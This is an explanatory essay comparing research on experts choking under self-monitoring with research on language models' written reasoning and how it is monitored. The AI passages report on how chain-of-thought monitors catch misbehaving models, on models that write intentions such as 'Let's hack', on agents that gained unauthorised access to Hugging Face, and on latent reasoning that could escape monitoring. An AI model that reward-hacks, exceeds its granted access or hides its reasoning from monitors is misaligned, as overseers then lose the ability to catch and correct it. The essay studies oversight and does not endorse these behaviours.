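# Does forcing explicit step-by-step control degrade skilled performance in people and in AI models?

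## What is forced step-by-step control, and what would count as a cost?

Forced step-by-step control means making a person or AI model carry out a task in explicit steps when they could have done it another way. A coach imposes it by telling a golfer to watch the angle of the club through the swing. An AI developer imposes it by requiring a language model, a program that generates text, to write out its reasoning before it answers. Psychologists have studied the human case for decades, and in some golf experiments experienced players putted worse when they attended to their stroke. Researchers on language models started from the opposite finding, that models usually answer hard questions more accurately when they reason in writing. They are trying to explain why written reasoning sometimes doesn't improve accuracy.

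### How a skill becomes automatic

The usual description of skill learning comes from the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner, who in 1967 divided it into three stages. *Conscious motor processing and the pressure-performance relationship* (Sullivan, Uiga and colleagues, 2022) summarises the model. In the cognitive stage, the learner knows the skill as a set of rules and concentrates hard on how to make each movement. In the associative stage, the learner thinks less and works on refining the skill and making it consistent. By the autonomous stage, the performance takes little effort, and much of the knowledge behind it has become implicit, which means the performer can use it without being able to state it. The skill is now proceduralised, meaning that it runs without conscious control of each step.

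A beginner has to recall a rule, work out how it applies and then act on it. This is slow, and it fails if they don't recall the rule in time. Practice replaces the recalled rule with a procedure that runs directly.

The psychologist Rich Masters proposed in 1992 that performers under pressure sometimes go back to explicit rules and try to control their movements with them, which he called reinvestment. As Sullivan and colleagues describe the theory, a movement that had become one unit then splits into smaller pieces, and the performer has to control each piece separately, much as a beginner does. This loads working memory, the small store that holds information while a person uses it, and adds opportunities for error.

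*C-SMB 2.0*, a review of research on learned sequences of key presses, calls Fitts and Posner's stage model a loose interpretation of everyday observation and of data on aimed movements. The review also adds a "reaction mode" before the model's first stage, lasting ten or twenty practice trials, in which people just respond to each signal. *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* objects to the idea that learning follows a single line of progress. It argues that several learning processes can run in parallel, so a tennis player may reason about her wrist while she adjusts her effort and draws on old memories of badminton. If that is right, telling an expert to think about the stroke changes the balance between processes that were already running, rather than returning her to the novice stage.

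### How a language model answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes each token by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. If someone asks for 17 × 24 and allows only the answer, the model has to get the first digit right in a single pass through those layers. If it can write out steps first, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and both numbers become input for the tokens that follow. Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer is called a chain of thought.

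*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this helps. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves up through the layers, and only written tokens can carry it from a late layer back to an early one. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must therefore pass at some point through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

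Users first got chains of thought by prompting an ordinary chat model to think step by step. Developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of thought before it answers, typically by rewarding correct final answers and leaving the reasoning ungraded. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a prompted chain has to meet the same standards of helpfulness and harmlessness as the model's other output, whereas the training of a reasoning model searches for whatever chains are most useful in reaching a rewarded answer.

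The comparison with people is already imperfect here, because explicit rules use up a golfer's working memory, while writing out steps gives a model working memory it would otherwise lack. We should therefore expect writing to help models by default, and a drop in performance would need an explanation.

Models also vary widely in how much they can do without writing. Latent reasoning is computation in a model's internal activations that it does not put into text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured it with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved problems that would take strong competition students an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests solved problems that would take them about 6 minutes. The more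 a model can do without writing, the more tasks it has for which writing is optional, and it makes sense to ask whether forced writing does harm only on those tasks.

### Attending, reporting and controlling

"Think about what you are doing" can be a request for several different things, and experiments often run them together.

Attending to a step means noticing it as it happens. Researchers induce this skill-focused attention with a probe. In a baseball experiment that Sullivan and colleagues describe, a batter in a simulator heard a tone and had to say whether the bat was moving up or down at that moment. In the comparison condition, known as a dual-task condition, the batter judged whether the tone was high or low, a second, unrelated task that draws attention away from the swing.

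Reporting means putting the performance, or a perception, into words, as a witness does when describing a face to the police. Controlling by explicit rules means using a stated rule to produce the movement, for instance keeping the wrists still because a coach said to. A person can do one of these without the others. The batter who answers "up" has attended to the swing and reported one word about it, but has not followed a rule about how to swing. The most widely used questionnaire in this field also scores self-consciousness about movement separately from conscious processing of it. A drop in batting performance under the probe is therefore weak evidence about the effects of coaching rules, and even weaker evidence about the effects of describing a face.

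Each demand has a rough counterpart in models. Attending is closest to writing out reasoning at all, since that takes the task through intermediate steps. Reporting corresponds to writing the reasoning in a prescribed readable form, such as numbered steps in the user's own language with nothing skipped, because the text must then be readable as well as support the calculation. Control by rules is closest to training. A developer can reward a model for reasoning in writing, or for a particular form of it, and the model then applies the constraint to every task without an instruction. Rewarding a particular form is called process supervision, and Korbak and colleagues give the examples of training that makes the chain of thought shorter, holds it to a certain style or requires valid steps.

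The comparison between people and models is weakest for attention. A batter who notices the bat is observing a movement that would be happening anyway, whereas a model that writes a line changes the input to everything it computes next.

### What counts as a cost

The cost of a constraint is the difference between performance without it and performance with it, all else equal:

$$\text{cost} = P_{\text{free}} - P_{\text{constrained}}$$

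Here $P$ is a score, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, for the same performer on the same tasks. A positive number is a loss, and a negative number means that the constraint helped. Studies of language models usually report the difference with the opposite sign. For example, *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's gain as its accuracy with a chain of thought minus its baseline accuracy when it answers directly.

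Most of the difficulty is in keeping "all else equal", especially compute, the amount of calculation a model uses to produce an answer. If accuracy is plotted against compute, with one curve for free performance and one for constrained performance, the vertical gap between the curves is the accuracy lost at equal compute, and the horizontal gap is the extra compute needed to reach equal accuracy. A model that answers just as well in readable steps but needs three times as many tokens has lost no accuracy, but its answers are slower and more expensive. OpenAI's term "monitorability tax" covers such costs when the purpose is to keep a model easy to monitor. In people, the equivalent of compute is mostly time, so if a surgeon is as accurate but slower under explicit control, the slowdown counts as a cost even though an accuracy score would not show it.

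A loss can also be temporary. A typist who changes to a new keyboard layout is slow for weeks, so a slow first afternoon doesn't show that the layout is bad. An expert told to attend to an unfamiliar detail may do worse at first for the same reason, as may a model told to reason in a format that was rare in its training. Researchers can test this by letting the performer practise under the constraint and then measuring again. If the gap closes, the loss came from switching methods.

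Even for the same set of answers, the measured cost of forced step-by-step control depends on which condition counts as "free". In a hypothetical example, a developer gives a model 100 questions and requires it to reason in numbered steps of plain English, and the model gets 80 right. The developer also runs the same questions under three other conditions.

| Comparison condition | Correct out of 100 | Average words written | Apparent cost of numbered steps |
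|---|---|---|---|
| Forced direct answer | 60 | 3 | −20 (a gain) |
| Requested direct answer | 84 | 120 | 4 |
| Chain of thought in any form | 88 | 170 | 8 |

In a requested direct answer, the developer asks for only the answer, but the model can still write whatever it likes. Suppose that on a 100-question test, the model reasons anyway on the 70 hardest questions and gets 63 right, and answers the other 30 briefly and gets 21 right, for a total of 84. In a forced direct answer, the developer writes the start of the answer into the model's reply and cuts the model off a few words later. Ariel and colleagues allowed 16 tokens. In this example, the model would still get 21 of the 30 easier questions right but only 39 of the 70 hardest, for a total of 60.

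All the subtractions are correct, but they measure different things. Numbered steps score 20 points higher than no written reasoning and 8 points lower than reasoning in the model's own form. The 4-point difference in the middle row is the change a user would see if numbered steps replaced the current prompt. It would be wrong to conclude from it that written reasoning makes the model less accurate, because the model also reasoned in writing on most of the "direct" answers. Ariel and colleagues found many models that reason at length even when asked for the answer alone. The 8-point gap was also not measured at equal compute, because the numbered steps took 300 words and the free reasoning took 170. The gap would probably be wider if both were limited to 170 words.

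Experiments on people have the same problem. A batter who answers questions about the bat is doing a second task, so a comparison with undisturbed batting mixes the effect of attending to the swing with the effect of doing any second task. The high-or-low tone task is meant to separate these effects, but it does so only if judging the tone is about as demanding as judging the bat.

### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

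Even if silent or free-form reasoning were always as good, people would still want to control how models reason, because they want to read the reasoning. They use three easily confused terms for what they want from it.

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores it from 0, for gibberish or text in a different language from the prompt, to 4, for reasoning that the user can follow without help. Confused or mistaken reasoning can still score 4. The paper separately scores coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same output.

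Faithfulness is how far the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. Perfectly legible text can still be unfaithful in three ways, which Davies and Bearman (2026) list in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. The model may settle the answer first and then make up a justification. It may need to produce the tokens to calculate, even though the words bear no relation to the calculation. Or the text may carry a hidden code in its choice and order of words.

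Monitorability is how well an observer can use a model's chain of thought to predict relevant facts about its behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a test. It depends on the observer as much as on the model. A chain of thought in Chinese that answers an English prompt scores badly for legibility on Emmons and colleagues' rubric, but a monitor that reads Chinese may have no trouble with it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word more broadly, applying it to everything an overseer can examine, including actions and outputs.

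Evidence for one of these properties does not establish another. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows this with models that looked for security flaws in computer code. Suppressing an internal signal associated with a step in the written reasoning changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random signals changed it in 5 to 11. That is modest evidence that the written step had a real counterpart inside the model. A jury of three other language models, given the code and the reference answer, then judged whether the reasoning was right. For the main model, the jury matched the human labels 42 percent of the time; always giving the most common label would have matched 53 percent. In one case the jury unanimously accepted an explanation of a memory error that two human experts rejected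 as technically impossible.

Overseers want readable reasoning because it can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models have often written down their intentions plainly, as in "Let's hack". An automated monitor can flag such a passage, and the operator can then block the action or send it to a person for review. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, monitors given the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors given only actions and final outputs. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as now typical for one advanced AI agent to check another by reviewing both its actions and its reasoning text. Davies and Bearman recount that after OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring, which had not been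 running, would probably have caught the activity.

Developers did not design chains of thought for monitoring, and they may not keep them readable by default. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models that predict text better also reason better without writing out their steps, and OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as models improve. Developers can't simply train models to produce reasoning that looks good, because that pressure may make the text a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision, as Korbak and colleagues warn. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports better results from training for monitorability directly, but does not establish whether the improvement survives further training. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, allows in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain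 of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that supervising the reasoning could be the right choice even if it makes models somewhat less monitorable.

Davies and Bearman think most leading developers regard monitorability as important, but that each may hesitate to pay for it without some assurance that its competitors will too. The size of this cost, in the sense defined above, will also depend on the comparison condition.

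## Do skilled performers get worse when they attend to each step?

In several experiments, skilled athletes performed worse when researchers made them attend to part of their own movement. The best-known results come from golf putting and soccer dribbling, and the losses were large. Psychologists and philosophers still disagree about whether the cause was the attention itself or the odd things the researchers asked the athletes to do.

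### Putting and dribbling under instruction

Beilock, Carr and colleagues (2002), in *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive*, tested 21 university students who had either played at least two years of high-school varsity golf or had a handicap below 8 (a handicap is a scoring allowance that is lower for better players). The students putted on an indoor carpet from spots 1.2 to 1.5 metres from a square of red tape, trying to make the ball stop on the tape. The experimenter measured how far from the centre of the square each ball stopped.

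Each golfer took 20 practice putts, then 20 putts in each of two conditions, whose order varied between golfers. In the skill-focused condition, they monitored the swing of the club and said "stop" aloud the moment the club head stopped after the follow-through. In the dual-task condition, they listened to recorded tones, one in each two-second interval, and said "tone" whenever they heard a particular target tone.

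On average, the ball stopped 15.09 cm from the target in practice, 13.74 cm in the dual-task condition and 19.44 cm under skill-focused attention. When the golfers attended to the club, the ball therefore stopped 4.35 cm farther from the target than in practice and 5.70 cm farther than when they listened for tones. The 5.70 cm difference is 1.26 standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. The test statistic in the paper implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3.4 to 8.0 cm for that difference, so chance is a poor explanation. The slight improvement from practice to the dual-task condition was not statistically significant.

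The practice putts always came first, which complicates any comparison with them. The golfers were still getting used to putting at a piece of tape on a carpet, so some of the improvement with the tones may have come from familiarity. But familiarity should have helped them in the skill-focused condition too, and they still got worse, so 4.35 cm is, if anything, an underestimate of how much that condition hurt their putting.

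Beilock and colleagues then ran a soccer experiment, which is more informative because it included novices and tested each player with both feet. Ten novices and ten players with an average of 13 years of competitive experience, all right-footed, dribbled a ball through a line of six cones as fast as they could, using only the assigned foot. In the skill-focused condition, they heard a tone at an unpredictable moment and said whether they had just touched the ball with the inside or outside of the foot. In the dual-task condition, they listened to a list of words and repeated "thorn" whenever they heard it.

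| Average time in seconds | Practice | Skill-focused attention | Dual-task condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, right foot | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novices, left foot | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 |
| Experienced, right foot | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Experienced, left foot | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 |

Attending to the foot slowed the experienced players by about a second and a half when they dribbled with the right foot. With the left foot, it made them almost a second faster than in practice. Although these players were right-footed, they were quicker with the left foot than the right while attending to their feet. Novices did best when attending to their feet, whichever foot they used, but part of their improvement over practice was probably warm-up, since they also sped up while listening for the word "thorn".

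Beilock and colleagues conclude that attention helps a skill that still needs step-by-step control and harms one that has become automatic. On this view, the players dribbled well with their left feet, but that skill had never become automatic. The result is neat because the same people answered the same question in both cases and only the foot changed. But it rests on very little data. Each number in the table averages two runs by each of ten people, and in those two runs an experienced player heard only two or three tones. The researchers also repeated any run that contained a dribbling error, so the times don't show whether attention made players lose the ball more often.

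### Hurrying the experts

In a 2004 follow-up, Beilock's group repeated the golf comparison with 18 experts and 18 novices but changed the skill-focused task. Golfers tried to keep the club head straight through the stroke and said "straight" as it met the ball. This time everyone had 35 putts to get used to the carpet before the practice block. The experts again putted worse when they attended to the club than in the practice block or with the tones. The novices putted worse with the tones than when they attended to the club.

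The group also tested the effect of speed on 20 new experts and 20 new novices. Each golfer took 120 putts with instructions to be accurate and take as long as they needed, and 120 with instructions to putt as quickly as possible, within three seconds of taking their stance. The experts' average time fell from 2.87 to 1.34 seconds, and the novices' from 2.50 to 1.07 seconds. The novices became less accurate, as people usually do when they hurry, but the experts' putts finished closer to the centre of the target, and more of them stopped on it.

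The researchers think that hurrying left the experts no time to interfere with their own strokes. One expert said much the same in a questionnaire afterwards, but the researchers did not measure what the golfers attended to. With a stopwatch, they also couldn't tell whether the golfers had shortened their preparation or their stroke. Perhaps the experts hit the ball more firmly when they hurried, and that happened to suit this carpet. The putts were also between 116 and 158 cm long, on a flat surface, so they needed little planning. An expert presumably needs some time to read a ten-metre putt across a slope.

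### How attention could break up a routine

Beilock and colleagues explain the damage with Masters's proposal that a skill splits into separate parts when the performer is under pressure. An ordinary putt can split into many parts. The list that three expert golfers helped make for the 2004 study has four planning steps and 18 execution steps, from where to put the ball relative to the feet to keeping the wrists from bending.

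An expert only has to start the routine, and the steps then run to the end. Once a golfer's attention has split the routine into units, the golfer has to start each one individually, which is slower and adds transitions that the intact routine did not have. Something can go wrong at every transition.

A made-up example gives a feel for how this adds up. Suppose that attention splits a stroke into five units, and that the golfer has a 2 percent chance of mistiming each of the four transitions. The chance of at least one mistake is then

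$$1 - 0.98^4 \approx 0.08$$

or about one putt in 12, even though each unit on its own is as good as before.

The mechanism also explains the novices' results. Novices still perform the skill as a series of separate steps, so attending to each step doesn't disrupt them, and they need that attention to keep the steps in order. A distracting task takes that attention away, which is why the tones hurt the novices' performance but not the experts'.

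If attending to each step breaks up a practised routine, the movement should become slower and less regular, which motion tracking can measure. In *The effects of conscious processing on golf putting proficiency and kinematics*, Toner and Moran (2011) tracked the putters of 14 golfers with handicaps between 0 and 6 on 2.5-metre putts. They asked each golfer to correct a particular flaw, such as a putter path that drifted to the left of the target, and the tracking confirmed that all 14 made the correction. The golfers' strokes became slower and much less consistent, as predicted. But their scores did not fall by a statistically significant amount, which surprised Toner and Moran. With only 14 golfers, they could easily have missed a small loss.

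They then had 18 golfers each putt in three ways: normally, while correcting a flaw, and while monitoring the strike. For the monitoring, golfers said after every putt where the ball had hit the putter face. Correcting a flaw again made the stroke less consistent but left the score about the same. Monitoring the strike lowered the score.

The putting results fit poorly with the idea that a routine splits into units. Golfers who deliberately changed their stroke disrupted it but still holed their putts. When they only observed their stroke, they scored worse, even though the putter's path, the rotation of its face and the point of contact stayed the same as in normal putting. Scores in the two conditions did not differ significantly from each other, so the results do not show that observing a movement is worse than controlling it. Other experiments fit the idea better. Toner and Moran describe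 one in which golfers' backswings and downswings took longer when they attended to the mechanics of the stroke, and another in which expert baseball players swung less regularly while monitoring the bat.

### Is saying "stop" the problem?

Golfers do not announce the end of their follow-through in a real round. The instruction to do so draws their attention to a moment that can no longer affect the putt, because the ball is already rolling. It also makes them prepare a word while they are still swinging.

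The dual-task condition also required a spoken word, and the golfers made about as many mistakes with it. They forgot to say "stop" on 2.9 percent of putts and missed a target tone on 3.1 percent. But the timing differed. A whole putt took about ten seconds, most of it spent lining up, and the target tone came about once every eight seconds. If the time from stance to contact was just under three seconds, as it was for unhurried experts in the 2004 study, golfers had to say "tone" during that period on roughly one putt in three. They had to say "stop" at the end of the swing on every putt. Speaking at a bad moment could therefore explain some of the 5.70 cm difference between the conditions.

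Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2015), philosophers and psychologists who study skill, object to more than the requirement to speak. In *Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking*, they compare the experiments to driving. A good driver keeps track of nearby cars, but would probably drive worse if a passenger told them to look out for red cars and name the make of each one. That wouldn't mean drivers should stop paying attention to cars. Similarly, a soccer player may well attend to the ball and the foot in a practised way, and being asked which side of the foot touched the ball could disrupt that attention.

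Christensen and colleagues accept that the experiments show "fairly convincingly" that attention to a movement can impair it, and that skill-focused tasks impair performance more than unrelated distractions do. They object to inferring from this that experts perform best without any awareness of what they are doing.

The philosopher Barbara Montero makes a similar argument in *Choking Under Pressure*. She thinks the probes disrupt experts' performance by directing their attention away from what they normally focus on. She also suggests that a probe may be more distracting for people who perform the task quickly, as experts usually do.

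The soccer results count against the suggestion about speed, because experienced players were also much faster than novices with the left foot, and there the question about the foot helped them. Her point about unfamiliar focus is harder to answer. An experienced player might have a settled way of attending to right-footed dribbling, which the question displaces. The same player might have no settled way of attending to the left foot, so any prompt to concentrate would help. That would produce the same reversal even if attention never broke a routine into steps. The left-foot result shows that the amount of practice matters, but both explanations predict that.

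One way to separate them is to ask experts to focus on something they would attend to anyway. Montero cites a 2010 experiment by Suss and Ward, in which expert shooters shot just as well while monitoring their trigger finger as while doing an unrelated task. Shooters learn to control the trigger carefully, so this focus was probably familiar. Toner and Moran also set out to use a less contrived task. Their golfers attended to where the ball struck the putter face, which golfers care about, and they got worse. A relevant focus therefore seems harmless in some cases but not others, and we can't conclude much more from two small experiments in different sports.

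The speed experiment partly avoids this objection. Nobody had to say anything or look for anything while putting, so an unfamiliar probe can't explain why experts did better with less time. But the evidence that attention was responsible is weaker there, for the reasons given above.

### Do experts use conscious control?

Montero and Christensen's group also argue that conscious thought is part of what makes experts good. Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016) propose in *Cognition in Skilled Action* that cognitive processes contribute to almost all skilled action. In their account, automatic processes handle much of the detail of a movement while thought adapts the movement to the situation, and the two work together throughout.

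If Christensen and colleagues are right, the laboratory tasks were too easy to show that distraction hurts experts. Golfers in these experiments made short putts on a carpet repeatedly. In the baseball experiment, experts swung at a virtual ball several hundred times and faced only two kinds of pitch, fast and slow. An expert can probably do this with little thought, so a stream of tones would not interfere. Christensen and colleagues expect that an unrelated task would hurt a batter's performance against an excellent pitcher in a complicated game. This prediction is worth testing because the case for automatic skill depends partly on the finding that distraction does not hurt experts, and that case would be considerably weaker if distraction hurt them as soon as the task got hard.

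Montero relies on the psychologist Anders Ericsson, who argued that automatic performance stops improving. In her example, most adults have tied their shoelaces thousands of times but are no better at it than they were as teenagers, and they would have to concentrate on it again to get faster or make a neater bow. Aspiring experts therefore have to resist automaticity, and Montero thinks that those who have practised in this thoughtful way can also think about relevant parts of the movement while they perform. *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, a study in which golfers spoke their thoughts aloud, provides some support for this because it found no significant difference between more and less skilled golfers in the number of thoughts about the mechanics of the stroke.

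The argument from practice is reasonable, but Beilock and colleagues had already accepted most of it. They wrote that attending to the steps can help an athlete take a skill apart and change it, even if performance suffers for a while. They also expected attention to plans and results to help experts, partly by keeping their minds off the steps. The remaining dispute is narrower. It concerns whether an expert should attend to a movement during the second or two it takes, when the result counts. Ericsson's argument doesn't settle this, because a golfer could benefit from thinking about her stroke while rebuilding it in practice and still play best in competition without thinking about it.

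Experts' own descriptions don't settle the question either. Coaches teach cricket batters to keep their eyes on the ball, and experienced batters seem to believe they do, but eye tracking suggests they do so less than novices. In an earlier experiment by Beilock and Carr, which Christensen and colleagues describe, experienced golfers remembered less than novices about the putt they had just made, as we'd expect if they were paying little attention to it. Christensen's group reply that a golfer might remember a putt much better on a difficult course against strong opponents.

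The answer also depends on who counts as an expert. The students in the 2002 golf study were good players, but they had two years of experience on a high-school team, far less than a professional has. Montero uses the word only for people who have kept improving through deliberate, thoughtful practice, and her claims are about them. The golfers in Toner and Moran's experiments, with handicaps of 6 or lower, are closer to her definition, and monitoring still made their scores worse.

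### Focusing on the body or on its effects

Gabriele Wulf and her colleagues work in a related and much larger body of research. They compare an internal focus, on the movements of the body, with an external focus, on the movement's intended effect. In experiments that Wulf published in 1998, people learning to use a ski simulator did better concentrating on its wheels than on their feet. She argues that attention to one's own body disrupts automatic control. This resembles Beilock's account, but Wulf expects an internal focus to harm beginners too, while Beilock's novices did better when they attended to their feet.

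Chua, Jimenez-Diaz and colleagues, including Wulf, combined 73 studies of immediate performance with 1,824 participants in *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning* (2021). Participants performed better with an external focus than with an internal one, by 0.26 standard deviations (g = 0.26). If scores follow a bell curve, an average score with an external focus would beat about 60 percent of scores with an internal focus. The advantage was larger (g = 0.58) in tests of how well people retained what they had learned. The advantage of an external focus did not depend on how skilled the participants were.

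McKay, Corson and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting bias, not external focus*, reanalysed the same data and estimated the effect on performance at 0.01. The difference comes from how they handled publication bias, the tendency for studies with exciting results to be published more often than others. If only successful studies are published, their average effect will be too high, and can be well above zero even when the true effect is zero.

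Nobody knows exactly how results went missing, so McKay and colleagues fitted 36 statistical models with different assumptions. Some assume that statistically significant results are more likely to appear in journals, or that results in the "wrong" direction are especially likely to disappear. Others test whether small, imprecise studies report larger effects than big ones. Some include no publication bias at all. McKay and colleagues then averaged the estimates, giving more weight to the models that fitted the data better. The resulting interval for performance ran from 0 to 0.17, and the data were 5.75 times as likely if there was no average effect as if there was one.

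Chua and colleagues also considered publication bias and concluded that no amount of it could reduce the effect to zero. They averaged only the studies that did not find a significant advantage for external focus, and the average was still positive. This method works if journals select results purely on statistical significance. McKay and colleagues point out that it fails if results that narrowly miss significance are also published more easily than those that miss it by a wide margin, or if results that favour an internal focus are the ones that go unpublished. The data fitted this more complex kind of selection better.

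Attention could still make a difference even though the average effect is 0.01, because McKay and colleagues estimated that the true effect varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.40. If that variation follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of the true effects lie between −0.39 and 0.41, and an internal focus would be better almost as often as an external one. External focus could help in some sports and hurt in others, but the variation could also come from differences in method or from errors in the data. The analysis can't separate these explanations. McKay and colleagues say that uncertainty remains and that their correction may have gone too far.

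A newer result is more favourable. *The farther, the better?* (Zang et al., 2025) combined 20 trials with 497 participants and found that focusing on something far from the body, such as the target, beat an internal focus by 0.59 standard deviations. It also beat focusing on something close to the body, such as the club, by 0.30, though the difference was not significant among novices. This would fit the view that experts should keep their minds on the goal, but I would not put much weight on the 0.59 until someone has analysed the newer trials with the methods McKay's group used. Zang et al. included few trials and planned to use simpler methods to deal with publication bias. When McKay and colleagues corrected the earlier studies of near and far external focus, the advantage of the far focus disappeared too.

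None of this directly tests Beilock's claim about experts. Her experiments compare attending to part of the skill with attending to something irrelevant, whereas Wulf's compare two ways of attending to the skill. The golfers who said "stop" were attending to the club during the swing, which Wulf classifies as external focus, and they putted worse. An average difference of zero between internal and external focus is compatible with both harming experts or with neither harming them. McKay's analysis does not give separate corrected estimates for experts and novices, so the average could hide opposite effects in the two groups.

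### How much to trust the published effects

McKay's reanalysis is an indirect reason for caution about Beilock's results, which come from the same kind of research. The studies it covers were mostly small, and none of the researchers had registered their plans in advance. The same is true of much of sports science. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* (Murphy, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 replications of studies that leading journals in the field had published between 2016 and 2021. Seven of the 25 (28 percent) found a significant effect in the same direction as the original and of a compatible size. The effects were generally much smaller in the replications.

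This is a strict standard, and a replication could find a real but smaller effect and still fail it. Beilock's experiments were also too old for the project to include. The project is a rough guide to how sceptical to be about a striking result from a small sports study when we know nothing else about it.

Beilock's group found the loss in putting twice, in different golfers and with different spoken words, and Toner and Moran found one in better golfers with another task. I think prompts of this kind probably make good golfers putt worse. The size of the loss is much less certain, and 5.70 cm may well be too high. The reversal between the experienced players' right and left feet is the best evidence that attention is harmful because the skill is automatic, but it comes from only ten people.

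## Does self-monitoring explain why people fail under pressure?

The golfers and soccer players in these experiments attended to their movements because a researcher told them to. According to the explicit monitoring account, pressure can also make anxious performers check each step of a practised skill, which disrupts it. Several experiments on putting and batting fit this account. But researchers have rarely shown that paying more attention to movement caused the drop in performance, and some failures under pressure look more like the result of worry.

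### Two accounts of choking

Psychologists call it choking when people perform worse than their skill would predict in a situation where they badly want to do well. Roy Baumeister proposed in 1984 that pressure makes people more conscious of how they are performing, which disrupts the automatic parts of the skill. People did worse in three of his experiments when they paid more attention to how they were performing, and in three others when they faced implicit competition, a cash incentive or an audience. His proposal would explain both sets of results, but attention and pressure could also harm performance separately.

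Baumeister also found that people who were not usually self-conscious choked more. Perhaps people who often watch themselves perform have learned to cope with the distraction. Masters's theory of reinvestment seems to predict the reverse. As Sullivan and colleagues describe it, people with a stronger habit of consciously controlling their movements are more likely to do so under pressure, so their performance should suffer more. Both claims could be true, because a person can be self-conscious without trying to control each movement.

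Distraction theory came out of research on exam anxiety. It holds that worry takes up working memory that the task needs, so a student who is thinking about failing an arithmetic test has less left for remembering the digit she has to carry. *Facing the fear* (2024), a review of pressure training for musicians, reports that researchers have turned increasingly to distraction theories over the past decade.

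The two accounts make different predictions:

| Task | If pressure causes monitoring | If pressure causes distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Practised movement | Worse | Little change |
| New movement | Better or no change | Worse |
| Hard mental arithmetic | Little change | Worse |

Worry takes up working memory, but a practised movement needs little of it, so worry does it little harm. Someone doing a long sum, like a beginner at golf, already attends to each step, so extra attention does no harm but worry does. Worry may affect skilled players more outside the laboratory, because on a real course it could spoil a golfer's choice of line even if the stroke itself is automatic.

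### Putting and alphabet arithmetic

Beilock and Thomas Carr tested the two accounts in experiments published in 2001. *When Performance Fails* (Beilock, 2003) reprints them in full. Beilock and Carr recruited 108 students with little or no golf experience. Half learned to putt, and the other half learned alphabet arithmetic, which means judging whether an equation such as "A + 2 = C" is true by counting along the alphabet.

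Everyone had 270 practice trials. In each half, a third of the people practised normally, and another third listened to recorded words while practising and responded whenever they heard "cognition". The rest practised in front of a video camera, believing that golf coaches or mathematics teachers would study the tapes.

The researchers then switched off the camera and recorded words, and the students did 18 trials without pressure and 18 under pressure. To create the pressure, the researchers offered each student $5 for improving by 20 percent. They also said that a partner had already improved by that much and would lose the money if the student failed.

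Before the offer, the three putting groups were about equally accurate. With money at stake, the students who had practised normally got worse, and so did those who had practised while distracted by recorded words. If distraction caused choking, that practice should have protected them. The students who had practised on camera did not choke, and their slight improvement could have been chance.

None of the three groups choked at alphabet arithmetic. They got about 95 percent right under pressure and answered faster than before. Beilock and Carr think this is because people get better at the task by remembering answers, and never develop a procedure that attention could disrupt. But the students had seen only nine equations, 30 times each, so by then the task may have needed too little working memory for worry to hurt their performance either.

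In a second experiment, 32 new beginners took the pressure test after 27 practice putts and again after 225 more. Half practised with the recorded words and half practised on camera. In the early test, both groups putted better when money was at stake. This is hard to reconcile with distraction theory, because beginners should need their working memory most. In the later test, the group that practised with the words got worse under pressure and the camera group got better. The early improvement could partly reflect practice, because the pressure putts always came second, but practice can't explain why one group later got worse.

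The camera result is the most useful one for coaches, but its cause is unclear because Beilock and Carr did not measure what the students attended to. Being filmed may have helped them get used to paying attention to their strokes, as the researchers believe, or it may have taught them to stay calm when something was at stake.

Beilock's later experiments used a harder kind of mental arithmetic, and their results favoured the distraction explanation. In modular arithmetic, a person judges whether the difference between two numbers divides exactly by a third number. For 43, 16 and 3, the difference is 27, which divides by 3, so the answer is yes. Pressure made people less accurate only on difficult problems that placed heavy demands on working memory and that they had not practised much. It did not reduce their accuracy on problems they had already solved 50 times. In putting, by contrast,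 practice made people vulnerable to pressure, so it is hard to explain both results with one mechanism.

### What batters notice about the bat

The psychologist Rob Gray measured attention more directly in 2004 with the baseball simulator described earlier. Twelve expert batters, some of them competing for money, heard a tone as they swung and judged either whether the bat was moving up or down or whether the tone was high or low. Under pressure, they timed their swings worse but judged the bat's direction more accurately. Their judgments of the tone did not improve. If pressure had only made them more alert, they would probably have improved at both.

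This is good evidence that the batters were paying more attention to the swing. It doesn't show that the attention caused the misses, because a batter who keeps missing may start paying more attention to his swing.

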